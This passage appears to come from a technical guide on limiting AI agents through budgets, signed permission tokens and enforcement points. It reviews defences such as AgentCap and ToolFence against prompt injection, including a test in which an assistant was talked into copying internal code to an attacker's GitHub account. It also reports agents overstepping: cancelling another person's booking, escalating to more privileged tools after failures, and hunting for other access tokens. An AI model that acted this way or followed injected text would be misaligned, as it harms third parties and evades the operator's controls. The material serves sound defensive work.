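A permitted edit can be just as harmful as a permitted message. SC Media's *The API was built for applications* (2026) describes a man in Melbourne who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The assistant found that the booking system let it cancel other members' places, so it canceled the place of the person ahead of him. He moved from fourth to third, and the assistant couldn't undo the cancellation. As with PocketOS's database, the damage took only one call, which cost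 almost nothing.

Agents seem to delete data or code more often than they lose money. Cyera lists 137 incidents in which an agent damaged a real system, lost money or acted without authorization. The text gives 65 deletions of data or code and 19 cases of financial harm, while the chart shows 69 and 10. On either count, deletions outnumber financial losses by more than three to one. The list includes only incidents that Cyera learned of, and a company may be able to hide a large bill more easily than a missing database.

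An agent can also use a permitted tool to send data or goods to the wrong recipient. In a test reported by Help Net Security, Mandiant's staff persuaded a company's internal assistant that it was taking part in an authorized security exercise and gave it an access token for a GitHub account they controlled. The company had approved GitHub as a destination, so the assistant was able to copy sensitive internal code to the testers' account. A list of approved websites was too coarse because anyone can open a GitHub account. The purchasing agent's list of approved suppliers has a similar gap. An injected instruction could make the agent order $200 of toner from an approved supplier and have it delivered to the attacker's address.

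*Bounded Agents* gives some idea of how many attacks take this form. Muruaga tested the paper's checks on InjecAgent, a benchmark in which a tool's output contains an instruction to misuse another tool. Rules against dangerous combinations of actions blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, which need one call to read the data and another to send it. Of the 510 attacks that do direct harm, 60.4% succeeded. Each of those needed only one permitted action, and the system doesn't check whether the details of such an action are harmless.

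### AgentCap: checking where the details came from

AgentCap, which Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao published in November 2026, does check those details. When the model proposes a call, it also has to give a purpose from a fixed list, such as paying a bill. AgentCap's policy engine issues a signed token for the call only if seven conditions hold:

1. AgentCap hasn't isolated the agent for earlier suspicious behavior.
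2. The tool is in the operator's catalog.
3. Protected arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, don't come solely from untrusted content.
4. The policy allows this tool for the stated purpose.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent already holds valid tokens for any steps that must come first.
7. The token wouldn't complete a forbidden combination.

Each token names the agent, session, action, resource and purpose, and it has an expiry time and a call budget.

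None of the seven conditions limits how many tokens an agent can obtain. In the bank transfer example, a budget of one call prevents the agent from using the same token twice, but the agent can ask for another token. Unlike the purchasing agent's daily budgets, AgentCap's call budgets therefore don't limit total spending, and an operator who wants that limit would still need a ledger.

The third condition provides much of the protection against injected payments. AgentCap records which values came from the user's request or from fields that the operator trusts, and which came from other sources, such as web pages. If an attacker's account number appears only on a supplier's page, AgentCap refuses the payment. It would allow the same payment if the user had supplied the number. The stated purpose is much weaker evidence, because a hijacked model can generate an acceptable one.

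The trust score starts at 0.8 by default. Each refusal or suspicious result multiplies it by 0.7, so three in a row reduce it to 0.56, 0.39 and 0.27. The agent loses permission to make changes after the second and all its permissions after the third. Each normal result closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1. The sample banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for transfers, so after one mistaken refusal, an agent that started at the default would need 79 normal results to get back to that level.

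Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on all 949 attacks in AgentDojo and all 1,054 in InjecAgent. They used GPT-4o (the 2024 model from the AgenTRIM tests) and the newer GPT-5.4.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AgentCap | Attack success with AgentCap | User's task completed under attack, without AgentCap | User's task completed under attack, with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
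| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 73.61% | 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 75.68% | 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 74.10% | 62.24% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 72.96% | 65.37% |

On AgentDojo, this protection barely reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed while under attack. Without an attack, that share fell by 3.1 points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. On InjecAgent, it fell by 11.7 and 5.9 points, respectively.

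The reduction in successful attacks is too large to be chance, but the true success rate may not be zero. The researchers ran each test once, and if the attacks were independent, no successes in 949 attempts would still be consistent with a true rate of about 0.3%. The attacks also came from the benchmarks and weren't designed to get past AgentCap. An attacker who knew the policy could look for a tool argument that it doesn't protect.

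AgentCap's policies also had an advantage because the researchers wrote them by hand for each area, using the benchmark's descriptions of its tools and user tasks, and fixed them before the tests. Few operators know every task in advance. In the comparison system, Progent, the model wrote the policies during each run. With GPT-4o, Progent completed 59.64% of the AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with AgentCap's 74.88%. Some of that gap is probably due to who wrote the policies. In *Bounded Agents*, Progent ran with handwritten policies and allowed no attacks in any area tested.

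Three kinds of attack still succeeded with GPT-4o. Some only made the model write a particular reply to the user, which involves no tool call for AgentCap to refuse. Others used an argument that the policy didn't protect. In the rest, the policy did protect the argument, but the attacker's value arrived through a field that nobody had labeled as untrusted. AgentCap's analyzer, which checks policies before deployment, doesn't yet detect the last two gaps.

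### How much the budgets contribute

The benchmark results are for AgentCap as a whole, so they don't show what its call budgets achieved. One of the paper's smaller experiments is more informative. The researchers gave an agent a legitimate job and had it attempt three malicious calls. All three went through when there were no restrictions, but AgentCap's full policy blocked them, and the agent finished its job. A third version with only the tokens' expiry times and call budgets admitted eight calls before the budget ran out.

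Eight calls got through because the budget allowed eight, and a budget of 20 would presumably have let through 20. Call budgets and expiry times alone can't distinguish a malicious call from a legitimate one, so they only ensured that the calls eventually stopped. The researchers built this single scenario to show the difference, but the result follows from how budgets work and doesn't depend much on the details.

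Muruaga's tests in *Bounded Agents* support the same conclusion. Muruaga inserted the attacker's call straight after the agent's first legitimate one, so that the results wouldn't depend on whether a model happened to resist the attack. The test covered 609 task-and-attack pairs from AgentDojo.

| Type of attack | Success without protection | Success with protection | Main check responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
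| Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the area | 0% | Forbidden combinations |
| Deleting things | 38.6% | 4.0% | Match with the user's stated task |
| Making false changes, such as calendar entries | 90.5% | 12.1% | Match with the user's stated task |

The paper's breakdown doesn't list budgets as having blocked any of these attacks. In a separate test, a budget of two transfers stopped an agent from making a third. The main test inserted each attack only once, so there were few calls for a budget to count. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well budgets limit repeated calls, which is their main purpose.

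Restricting permissions can also prevent many attacks without counting anything. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, which sets a programming agent's permissions for a task before the agent reads any of the project's files. Each sub-agent gets a narrower set. In tests with instructions hidden in five kinds of places, the injected action took effect in 3 of 75 runs, compared with 33 to 47 of 75 under three looser arrangements. The agents using CapScope completed 68 of their 75 repairs. But CapScope doesn't prevent an agent from misusing a permission it holds. If the purchasing agent does that, the $200 cap and the $500 budget limit the loss.

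### Forcepoint's simulation

Budgets are most useful against attacks that rely on repetition. Forcepoint simulated one called *agent-tool fan-out*, in which a research agent looks up a topic and a poisoned source returns a list of related topics to investigate. Each of those lookups returns more topics, without end. According to SC Media, an agent without protection made 500 calls and spent $10, while a protected agent made one call and spent $0.02.

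The contrast comes mostly from the settings. Forcepoint chose the price of $0.02 per call and stopped the "unlimited" agent at 500 calls, so the $10 is not an estimate of what a real attack would cost. Forcepoint also used a simulated lookup instead of a live website, and it had not seen this attack in practice.

In Forcepoint's simulation, the protected agent had a call budget, a limit on how many levels of topics it could follow, and a *circuit breaker*, which stops a run when tasks multiply too quickly. Because all three applied together, the simulation doesn't isolate the budget's effect. Unless the budget was a single call, one of the other two must have stopped the agent first.

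Without such limits, the cost can grow very quickly. If every page lists five new topics and the agent follows them for four levels, it makes

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 lookups.

At the purchasing agent's price of $0.10, that would cost $78.10, and a fifth level would bring the total to $390.60. The $40 budget limits the loss no matter how many topics the pages list.

The operator may not notice such an attack by looking at the agent's work. Tech Times' *AI Agents Can Be Tricked Into Burning Cash* (2026) reports on a study in which malicious tools raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times while the agent still completed its task. At that rate, a two-cent query would cost about $13.

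A daily budget can also be too high to stop a small attack. In Forcepoint's simulation, the purchasing agent's $40 lookup budget would not have blocked any of the 500 calls, because together they cost only $10. The cap of 25 lookups per purchase would have stopped the agent after it had spent 50 cents.

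## Handling refusals without losing the protection

Refusing every call that has no budget creates problems. Legitimate work stops when an operator forgets to set a budget or sets it too low. Operators who are tired of refusals often grant budgets that are far too large. An attacker can also use up a budget on purpose to stop the agent from doing its job. A company that handles these problems badly will probably switch the limits off.

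### Four responses to a refusal

Suppose a customer returns a box of toner, and the office manager asks the purchasing agent to refund the $30. The refunds toolset has no budget, so the enforcement point refuses the call. The operator has to decide in advance what happens after such a refusal.

| Response | What happens to the refund | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the task | The agent halts and reports the refusal | All its other work waits too |
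| Continue without the tool | The agent does its other work and leaves the refund undone | Someone has to notice the missing step |
| Ask a person | The manager makes the refund by hand | People tire of requests |
| Make a small temporary grant | The toolset opens for this one refund | A careless grant can let an attacker in |

Continuing without the tool is usually the best default, because nobody has to attend to it and it gives an attacker nothing. But an agent's summary isn't a reliable record of what it did, so the enforcement point should attach a list of refused calls to the agent's report. The manager can then see that the customer is still waiting for $30.

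Stopping the agent makes more sense after repeated refusals. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a second model checks risky actions and blocks those that look dangerous. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude then gets the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer path. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program stops the model and asks a person, or ends the process if nobody is there to ask. An operator can count budget refusals the same way. One refused refund probably means a gap in the budget file, but 20 suggest a loop or a hijacked model.

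### What to put in the refusal message

The agent and the operator need different information, which also depends on why the enforcement point refused the call.

| Reason | Message to the agent | Message to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| No budget exists | Refunds are closed for this task. Retrying won't help. Don't look for another way to send the money. | The agent tried to refund $30 on order 4471. Enter zero to keep refunds closed, or approve a grant. |
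| Budget used up | This $60 order exceeds the $40 left today. The budget resets at midnight. | The agent spent $460 of its $500 by 2 p.m. Check today's orders before adding money. |
| Ledger unavailable | No orders can go out at the moment. Leave this one in the queue and do other work. | The ledger stopped responding at 2:05 p.m. Three orders are waiting. |

If all three cases returned the same "request failed" message, the agent might keep retrying the refund, or give up on an order that could have gone out ten minutes later. The operator wouldn't know whether to edit the budget file, look for an attack or restart a server.

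Telling the agent that $40 remains in the budget helps it choose a smaller order. It also helps an attacker who controls the agent, but only slightly, since the attacker could estimate the balance anyway by requesting a large amount and asking for less after each refusal.

The message should also make clear how far the refusal extends. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends that permission systems distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. If the manager rejects the refund because $30 is the wrong amount, the agent can propose another. If the manager doesn't want the agent to issue refunds at all, proposing another amount only wastes time.

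### Failed calls and more powerful tools

The wording of a refusal matters because agents often respond to a failed call by choosing a more powerful tool. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* measures this with ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of 544 simulated tasks. Each task comes with three ordinary tools and three that have wider access or skip safety checks, and any of the six can do the job. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, and the agent has five turns. Using a more powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones counts as a violation.

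Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of the tasks, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did it in 64.9%. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 tasks, but it turned to one in 13 tasks after an ordinary tool failed and in 35 after two failed. Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably help. One such method cut Qwen2.5-7B's harm score on a safety benchmark from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's violations on ToolPrivBench rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

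Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same tasks on eight models. When every tool worked, Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of the tasks. When the ordinary tools failed at first, it committed violations in 56.6%. The researchers then tried two remedies. One was a label on each tool giving its level of privilege and a cost from 1 to 10. The other was an instruction to use the least privilege and, after a failure, to retry the tool or try another at the same level. These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model:

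| Help given to the model | Used a powerful tool too early | Finished without any powerful tool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 51.1% |

The labels mostly delayed the problem. In one task, the model had to publish an article. With neither remedy, it tried one ordinary tool and then a powerful one. With labels alone, it tried all three ordinary tools once before using the same powerful one. With both remedies, it retried the first ordinary tool, which worked.

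Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the opposite problem. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure, so without help it finished only 19.9% of the tasks. The instruction raised that to 32%.

These tests used temporary errors, not budget refusals, and newer models may behave better. Still, the results suggest that ordinary code should handle temporary faults before they reach the model. If the ledger doesn't respond to a reservation request, the order hasn't gone out, so the enforcement point can safely retry for a minute or two. If the fault lasts, the enforcement point should tell the agent to wait and never suggest another tool.

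An agent may try a substitute even after a clear refusal message. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes Claude trying to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. In another case from Anthropic, an agent that hit a login error searched for other access tokens, much as the PocketOS agent did.

A substitute for a refused tool also fails if it has no budget, but it may work if it is in an open toolset. If the purchasing agent can't refund $30, it could use one of its 50 edits to add $30 of store credit to the customer's record. For each closed toolset, the operator should therefore look for open tools that can produce the same effect. Here, edits to customer balances belong in a separate tool with no budget, like edits to bank details.

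### Approval fatigue

If the agent asks a person about every refusal, that person may soon stop reading the requests. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do consider some requests, although they may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

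The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual. The drop over the session is consistent with fatigue, but the comparison is between different testers. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify making auto mode the default. In its earlier article, Anthropic reported that auto mode missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, and warned against using it to replace careful human review of critical systems.

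Tired users also grant too much. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission prompts switched off. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports, and in 80 of them users had let the agent act without asking.

Writing rules in advance doesn't necessarily solve this. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. People who could set standing rules chose "ask" for most of them, so the prompts returned. Their rules also blocked less overreach than approving each action separately did.

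Budgets should lead to far fewer approval prompts, because nobody has to approve a call that fits its budget. On a normal day, the purchasing agent would make 250 lookups and several orders without asking anyone. The few remaining requests are more likely to deserve attention.

An attacker can still try to wear the approver down by flooding them with requests. In tests with simulated approvers, *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found that this always worked without a limit on the number of requests, and worked in 45–60% of trials under most designs with one. The enforcement point should therefore combine repeated requests into one, and treat a rejection as final for the rest of the task unless the manager invites another proposal. Each request should also describe its effect, such as "send $30 to the customer on order 4471". In 31 of the 290 incident reports, the approval prompts lacked information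 users needed, typically because they showed a command without explaining what it would do.

Offering a narrower permission helps too. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system that let people limit a permission to, say, one folder. People using it granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often as people using ordinary prompts.

### A $30 grant for ten minutes

For the toner refund, the narrow choice is a grant for that one payment. Suppose the manager approves it at 2:00 p.m. The enforcement point then writes a new entry in the ledger:

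```
toolset:       refunds
total:         $30.00
per-call cap:  $30.00
calls:         1
recipient:     card used for order 4471
sub-agents:    none
resets:        never
expires:       2:10 p.m.
```

After the approval, the agent has to request the refund again, and the enforcement point checks the new call against the entry before any money is sent.

| Time | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2:02 | Refund $30 to a card named on a supplier's page | Refused, wrong recipient |
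| 2:03 | Refund $35 to the customer's card | Refused, over the cap |
| 2:04 | Refund $30 to the customer's card | Allowed |
| 2:06 | Refund another $30 to the customer's card | Refused, nothing left |

The recipient is the most important line in the grant. Without it, the injected call at 2:02 would have taken the $30 before the real refund went through. The ten minutes start when the manager approves the grant, because approval may come long after the request. If the agent doesn't act by 2:10, it has to ask again.

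A permanent refunds budget of $30 a day would be more convenient, but an attacker could send $210 a week from it to any card. With the temporary grant, the worst outcome is that this customer gets $30 by mistake.

If the payment processor doesn't reply, the $30 stays charged even after the grant expires, as with any call whose outcome is unknown. Someone has to check with the processor before approving a second grant.

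The manager's approvals should have a budget too. If the operator lets the manager approve at most $100 of refunds a month, even a manager who approves everything can't lose more than that. If legitimate requests regularly reach the limit, the company probably needs a standing refunds budget, restricted to orders that customers have returned.

### ToolFence: a model as the reviewer

A second language model can review requests when no manager is available. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, built a system that works this way. Before the task starts, a model turns the user's request into a list of permitted calls, without seeing any outside content. Ordinary code then checks each call the agent proposes. A call can run only if

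stage ∧ tool ∧ arguments ∧ (uses left > 0).

A call is allowed only if the task has reached the right stage, the tool and its effect match a permission, sensitive arguments such as a recipient come from an approved source, and the permission has uses left. The last condition doesn't apply to reusable permissions or read-only calls.

If the list doesn't include a permission the agent needs, the code refuses the call and records a proposal. An isolated model reviews the proposal, with instructions to deny it when unsure. The reviewer is given the kind of source each argument must come from, but the description of the arguments leaves out values such as account numbers. If the reviewer approves, the code adds a permission limited to certain arguments, one stage of the task and a set number of uses. The agent must then propose the call again, as with the $30 refund.

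On AgentDojo with the model Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced attack success from 21.2% to 0%. Without attacks, the agent's task completion rate fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. AgentCap reduced task completion more on the same benchmark, though with different models.

Li and colleagues also removed parts of ToolFence to see what each contributed. They ran these tests with Llama 3.3 70B on another benchmark, which combines injected text with false entries in the agent's memory.

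| Version | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 45.4% | 40.1% |
| Full ToolFence | 5.1% | 44.3% |
| No new permissions during the task | 4.8% | 35.8% |
| No checks on arguments | 24.0% | 45.0% |

With a fixed list, the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with no protection, which supports the objection that refusing by default stops legitimate work. Reviewed grants raised task completion above the unprotected level and barely changed how often attacks succeeded.

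A separate test shows why a grant needs several limits. The researchers replayed proposed calls from AgentDojo's banking tasks and counted how many unauthorized ones each kind of grant would allow. A grant limited only to a particular tool allowed 89.3%. Also checking the source of the arguments reduced this to 84.5%, adding a check of the stage reduced it to 45.2%, and adding a limit on the number of uses reduced it to 6.0%. None of these limits blocked a legitimate call. The researchers had added many of the mistimed and repeated calls, so the sizes of the last two drops depend on the mix they chose.

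ToolFence is much weaker against an attacker who spreads instructions over several records to make a harmful step look necessary for the task. These attacks still succeeded in 29.4% of cases with Qwen3-max, down from 76.3% without protection, and the reviewer sometimes granted too much.

ToolFence also stores the kinds of permission it has approved. If the reviewer allows a payment to a recipient named by the user once, later sessions can make similar payments without another review. Each limit on uses applies to one task, so it doesn't cap the total across tasks. An operator could reasonably let a model approve an extra dollar of lookups, with a daily limit in the ledger, but a person should approve refunds.

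### Draining a budget to stop the work

An attacker who can't take more than $40 through the lookup budget may settle for using it up by 9:30 a.m., leaving the agent unable to compare prices for the rest of the day. Separate budgets confine the disruption to lookups, and because each purchase is capped at 25 lookups, the attacker would have to disrupt 16 purchases to use all 400.

The budget for the agent's own model is easier to drain. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, studied the cost of rereading old tool results at every model call. If the first input has *P* tokens, each tool result adds *T*, and the agent makes *N* model calls, the total input is

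*N* · *P* + *N*(*N* − 1)/2 · *T*.

With *P* = 1,000 and *T* = 800, 10 calls use 46,000 tokens and 20 calls use 172,000, so doubling the number of calls nearly quadruples token use.

A malicious tool can run up an agent's bill by returning long but plausible results and inviting the agent to fetch the next page. Zhang and colleagues calculated the cost of 69 such attacks at list prices. In 51 of them, the session cost more than $0.10, and the most expensive cost $3.40. None of nine ordinary sessions cost more than $0.025. Without a budget, the bill keeps growing for as long as the agent continues. A budget limits the bill, but the agent may run out of money before it finishes its real task.

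A low cap can also stop long tasks when nobody is attacking. In tests on 24 such tasks, an agent using Mistral Small 4 completed 13 with a fixed cap of $0.10. It completed 22 when the cap started at $0.10 but could rise to $0.13 or $0.16 once the operator's program confirmed that the agent had reached certain milestones.

The researchers didn't test a fixed cap of $0.16, which might have worked just as well. The milestones matter more during an attack, because a tool that keeps the agent busy without progress can't unlock the extra money. The agent's or tool's own claims of progress don't count.

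The operator can also reduce the cost of keeping old results by replacing them with short summaries of the facts, which Zhang and colleagues did with ordinary code. With these summaries, the agent completed 10 of 12 tasks that depended on earlier results using one provider's model, and 11 using another's. When the code deleted the old results instead, the agent completed two with each model. On a different set of tasks, keeping the results in full cost 21–36% more than summarizing or deleting them.

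An operator who finds the lookup budget empty at 9:30 should check the ledger to see what used the money before refilling it. If one supplier's pages prompted most of the lookups, the operator can block that supplier and add perhaps $5. Software that refilled the budget automatically would let an attacker drain it repeatedly.

Zhang and colleagues also recommend letting people lower, but not raise, a limit set by someone with more authority. Under that rule, the office manager could add the $5 only if the operator had already set money aside for the manager to release.

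## Checking products and finished deployments

An operator who buys an agent platform or a spending control needs to know what the product does when nobody has set a limit, and whether it blocks calls or only sends an alert.

### What products do without a limit

Model providers limit spending for an account or part of it, such as a project. OpenAI's *Spend limits* explains that a customer can set a monthly amount for the whole organization or for one project. Requests above that amount still go through unless someone has also turned on a hard limit. Spending can slightly exceed even a hard limit, because the limit takes time to reach all of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's *Rate limits and spend with Terraform*, a guide to configuring projects by script, sets up only an alert.

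A workspace in an Anthropic account uses the organization's limit if it has none of its own, and the default workspace can't have its own. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the standard usage tiers also have monthly caps, so customers on those tiers have an upper limit even if they set nothing. By contrast, Mistral AI's *Manage Workspace usage and limits* says that a workspace starts with no monthly cap, and that clearing the amount box resets the limit to "Never".

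Google's project caps for Gemini are optional too. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* warns that they take effect about ten minutes late and that the customer pays for the overrun. The thief who ran up $82,314 on Gemini in 48 hours spent an average of $286 every ten minutes, so even a late cap would have prevented most of that loss. At its pace, Mandiant's runaway accounting agent would have spent more than $8,000 in ten minutes.

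Agent platforms control tools more directly. Anthropic's *Permission policies* describes how an operator sets a policy for each toolset in Claude Managed Agents, a service for running agents. Docker's *Permissions* describes a "restricted" mode for unattended agents. This mode runs calls labelled safe and refuses destructive or unknown ones without asking anyone. AgentOS gives a new agent no tools, but it treats a token quota of 0 as unlimited. In Agenta's *Control what an agent can do*, a new agent starts with every tool allowed.

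SatGate (2026) sells a gateway that can refuse an agent's call because of a budget, a missing payment or a tool permission. The gateway gives each agent its own budget. SatGate points out that when several agents share an OpenAI project, one runaway loop can use up the limit for all of them.

| Control | What it covers | If nobody sets it | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI spend limit | Organization or project | Only the usage limit OpenAI assigns the organization applies | Alerts, or blocks if someone turned on the hard limit |
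| Anthropic workspace limit | Workspace | The organization's limit applies | Blocks |
| Mistral AI spending limit | Workspace | No workspace cap | Blocks |
| Google project cap | Project | No project cap | Blocks, about ten minutes late |
| Claude Managed Agents policy | Toolset or single tool | Built-in tools run, and MCP tools wait for approval | Has no budget |
| Docker safety mode | Session | Read-only tools run, and others wait for approval | Has no budget |
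| AgentOS tool list | One agent's tools | Refuses every tool | Has no budget |
| AgentOS token quota | One agent | No limit | Blocks later calls |
| SatGate budget | One agent | Test before relying on it | Blocks before the call |
| Agenta policy | Agent or single tool | Every tool runs | Has no budget |

The table includes budgets and toolset policies, but no budget for a specific toolset. An operator who wants one has to add a ledger.

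Claude Managed Agents has a convenient place for a budget check. If a toolset's policy is `always_ask`, the session pauses before each call, sends out the tool's name and arguments, and waits for a reply of "allow" or "deny". A person would normally answer, but the operator's own program can do it instead. For a $60 order, the program would reserve $60 in the ledger and reply "allow". If only $40 were left, it would reply "deny" and include the remaining balance in a message to the agent. Anthropic's policies don't cover custom tools, which run in the operator's own program, so that program should check the budget before running them.

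A ledger also makes it easier to withdraw a toolset. A running session keeps the policies it started with, so tightening a policy affects only later sessions. But if the operator's program answers every request, deleting a toolset's budget entry stops the next call to that toolset.

Docker's restricted mode also has gaps. A custom rule that allows a tool overrides the mode. If the agent's author chose restricted mode, a session created through Docker's API can lose that setting and go back to asking for approval if the server restarts before the session's first run. Docker warns that the mode isn't a security boundary and recommends a sandbox for isolation.

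### Faults in AgentOS's sample code

The AgentOS documentation includes the code for its permission check. An agent with no permissions on record can't use any tool, which is the right default. The token quota is much less safe. The code checks it only if it is above zero, so a zero, negative or missing quota means no limit. If the code can't get the agent's token usage, it counts the usage as zero.

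The documentation gives the check in both TypeScript and Rust. The sample settings call the quota `maxTokensPerHour`, but the Rust version reads `max_tokens_per_hour`. Unless other code converts the name, the Rust version finds no quota and lets the agent use unlimited tokens, even though the operator set a limit.

The tool list has a similar problem. According to the documentation, permission for `tool::web_search` covers only an exact match, but the code accepts any name that starts with `tool::web_search`. If a server later added a tool called `tool::web_search_and_buy`, the agent could use it immediately. The deployed product may differ from these samples, but testers can check it for each fault.

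A control can also change after the operator has checked it. In *OpenAI*, a blog post from May 2024, Willison welcomed a project limit that was supposed to reject requests once a project exceeded its monthly amount. A customer later wrote in *Project limits not being respected*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that the limits now only sent notifications. According to the customer, OpenAI's support staff had confirmed this and said the documentation was wrong. OpenAI now offers hard limits again. An operator who tested the limit in 2024 and never repeated the test could have gone without a hard limit for some time.

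### What the framework audit found

For the June 2026 audit, Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, and recorded the exact version of each so that others could repeat the audit. Mellafe Zuvic traced a call from the model's output to the tool, looking for code that had to approve the call's actual values before the tool ran and that would refuse the call if it couldn't approve them.

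| Framework | What it checks by default | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | The tool exists, and usually that the arguments have the right form | Any well-formed value |
| LlamaIndex | The tool exists | Whatever arguments the model supplies |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | The action is on a list, and the account key permits it | The model's choice of amount, customer, price or web address |

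LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit all failed the check. LangChain lets a developer attach functions that observe each call, but the functions' return values can't stop it. A developer can add human approval to LangChain or LlamaIndex, but neither requires it. Stripe's checks are useful for blocking whole sets of tools, since a key without refund permission can't issue refunds. If the key does have that permission, the toolkit forwards a refund request whether it is for $10 or $10,000, so any limit on the amount has to come from Stripe or the developer.

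The audit covered default behavior in public code and didn't test any live service. Stripe also runs a remote server whose internal checks Mellafe Zuvic couldn't see. The audit therefore found missing protections that a developer is expected to add, and Mellafe Zuvic doesn't report them as software vulnerabilities.

Mellafe Zuvic's tests of ScopeGate are a good model for testing any enforcement point. One set contained 48 disguised or malformed calls. Some changed the capitalization of an account name, added invisible characters or replaced a letter with a lookalike from another alphabet. Others misspelled the tool's name, used the wrong type of data or gave an impossible amount. ScopeGate refused all 48 after Mellafe Zuvic fixed the NaN fault.

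In another test, the model GLM-5.2 played an attacker and saw the reason for each refusal. Over 40 rounds, it made 29 unauthorized requests, and ScopeGate refused them all. Nine other attempts were malformed, and two were harmless calls that ScopeGate allowed. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls, so it wasn't refusing everything. However, Mellafe Zuvic wrote both the defence and the tests, and a determined attacker could try far more than 40 times.

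### PayPal's budgets for model families

PayPal runs a gateway that comes closer to separate budgets, although its budgets cover models instead of tools. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the gateway, which is built on Envoy, a widely used network proxy. In September 2026 it served more than 12,000 developers and handled about 200 billion tokens a day.

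The gateway records how much each user has spent on each model in each day, week and month. Every model has tags, such as its vendor and its family, and a budget applies to one tag or one model. The share of a budget that a user has spent is

*ρ* = (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + …) / *θ*,

where *θ* is the budget in dollars and *c*₁, *c*₂, … are the user's spending on each model it covers. The gateway refuses a request if *ρ* has reached 1 for a blocking budget that covers the requested model, unless an approved exception raises the limit.

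Suppose a developer has $100 a month for a vendor's largest models and has spent $70 on one and $30 on another. Then *ρ* is 1, and the gateway blocks both models. The developer can keep working with smaller models, as long as no wider budget has run out.

Since a model can have several tags, budgets can overlap. The purchasing agent could likewise have an overall budget for payments, in addition to separate budgets for orders and, if refunds are ever allowed, for refunds. Orders would then stop when either the order budget or the overall payments budget ran out.

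The per-model records also let a new budget count earlier spending. If an administrator adds a $50 monthly cap for someone who has already spent $80, the gateway can block that person immediately. PayPal therefore tests new budgets in "shadow mode", which records what they would have blocked without blocking anything. An operator can also use shadow mode when lowering a budget, but should not use it for a toolset with no budget, because every call would go through.

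In the sample rule that Sasidharan and colleagues give for PayPal's gateway, the gateway blocks a request only if it finds a budget that has run out. Deleting the budget therefore removes the limit, whereas the design described here would refuse the request. They enable new rules by default because a cap that someone forgot to enable "silently does nothing". The gateway does refuse requests if the service that checks them is down or, once enforcement is on, if a spending check hits an error.

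The gateway adds the cost of a request to the user's total only after the model has replied, so spending can exceed the cap, as it can with any cap that counts costs afterward.

### An acceptance test

Before giving the purchasing agent real money, the operator should test a copy connected to a mock supplier and a mock payment processor that record every request. The operator should send scripted calls straight to the enforcement point, because a model asked to order −$100 of paper might decline, leaving the enforcement point's check untested.

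| Action | Expected result | Sign of failure in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Place a normal $60 order | The order goes out, and the ledger charges $60 | A refusal |
| Delete the orders budget, then order $60 of paper | Refusal and a report to the operator | An approval that names no budget |
| Add a tool called `look_up_price_and_buy`, then call it | Refusal until someone assigns it to a toolset | A charge to the lookups budget |
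| Set the refunds budget to null, then to zero, requesting $10 each time | Two refusals, and a report that null is a faulty entry | An approval with a limit of null, 0 or "unlimited" |
| With $150 left, send two $100 orders at once | One order goes out | Two approvals that each show $150 available |
| Disconnect the ledger, then order $60 of paper | Refusal, and the supplier receives nothing | An approval that shows $0 used |
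| Stop the enforcement point after it sends a $60 order but before the reply, then restart it | The $60 stays charged, the outcome is unknown, and the supplier has one order | A second identifier for the same order, or $60 back in the budget |
| Place an order for −$100 | Refusal, and the balance stays the same | A balance that rises by $100 |

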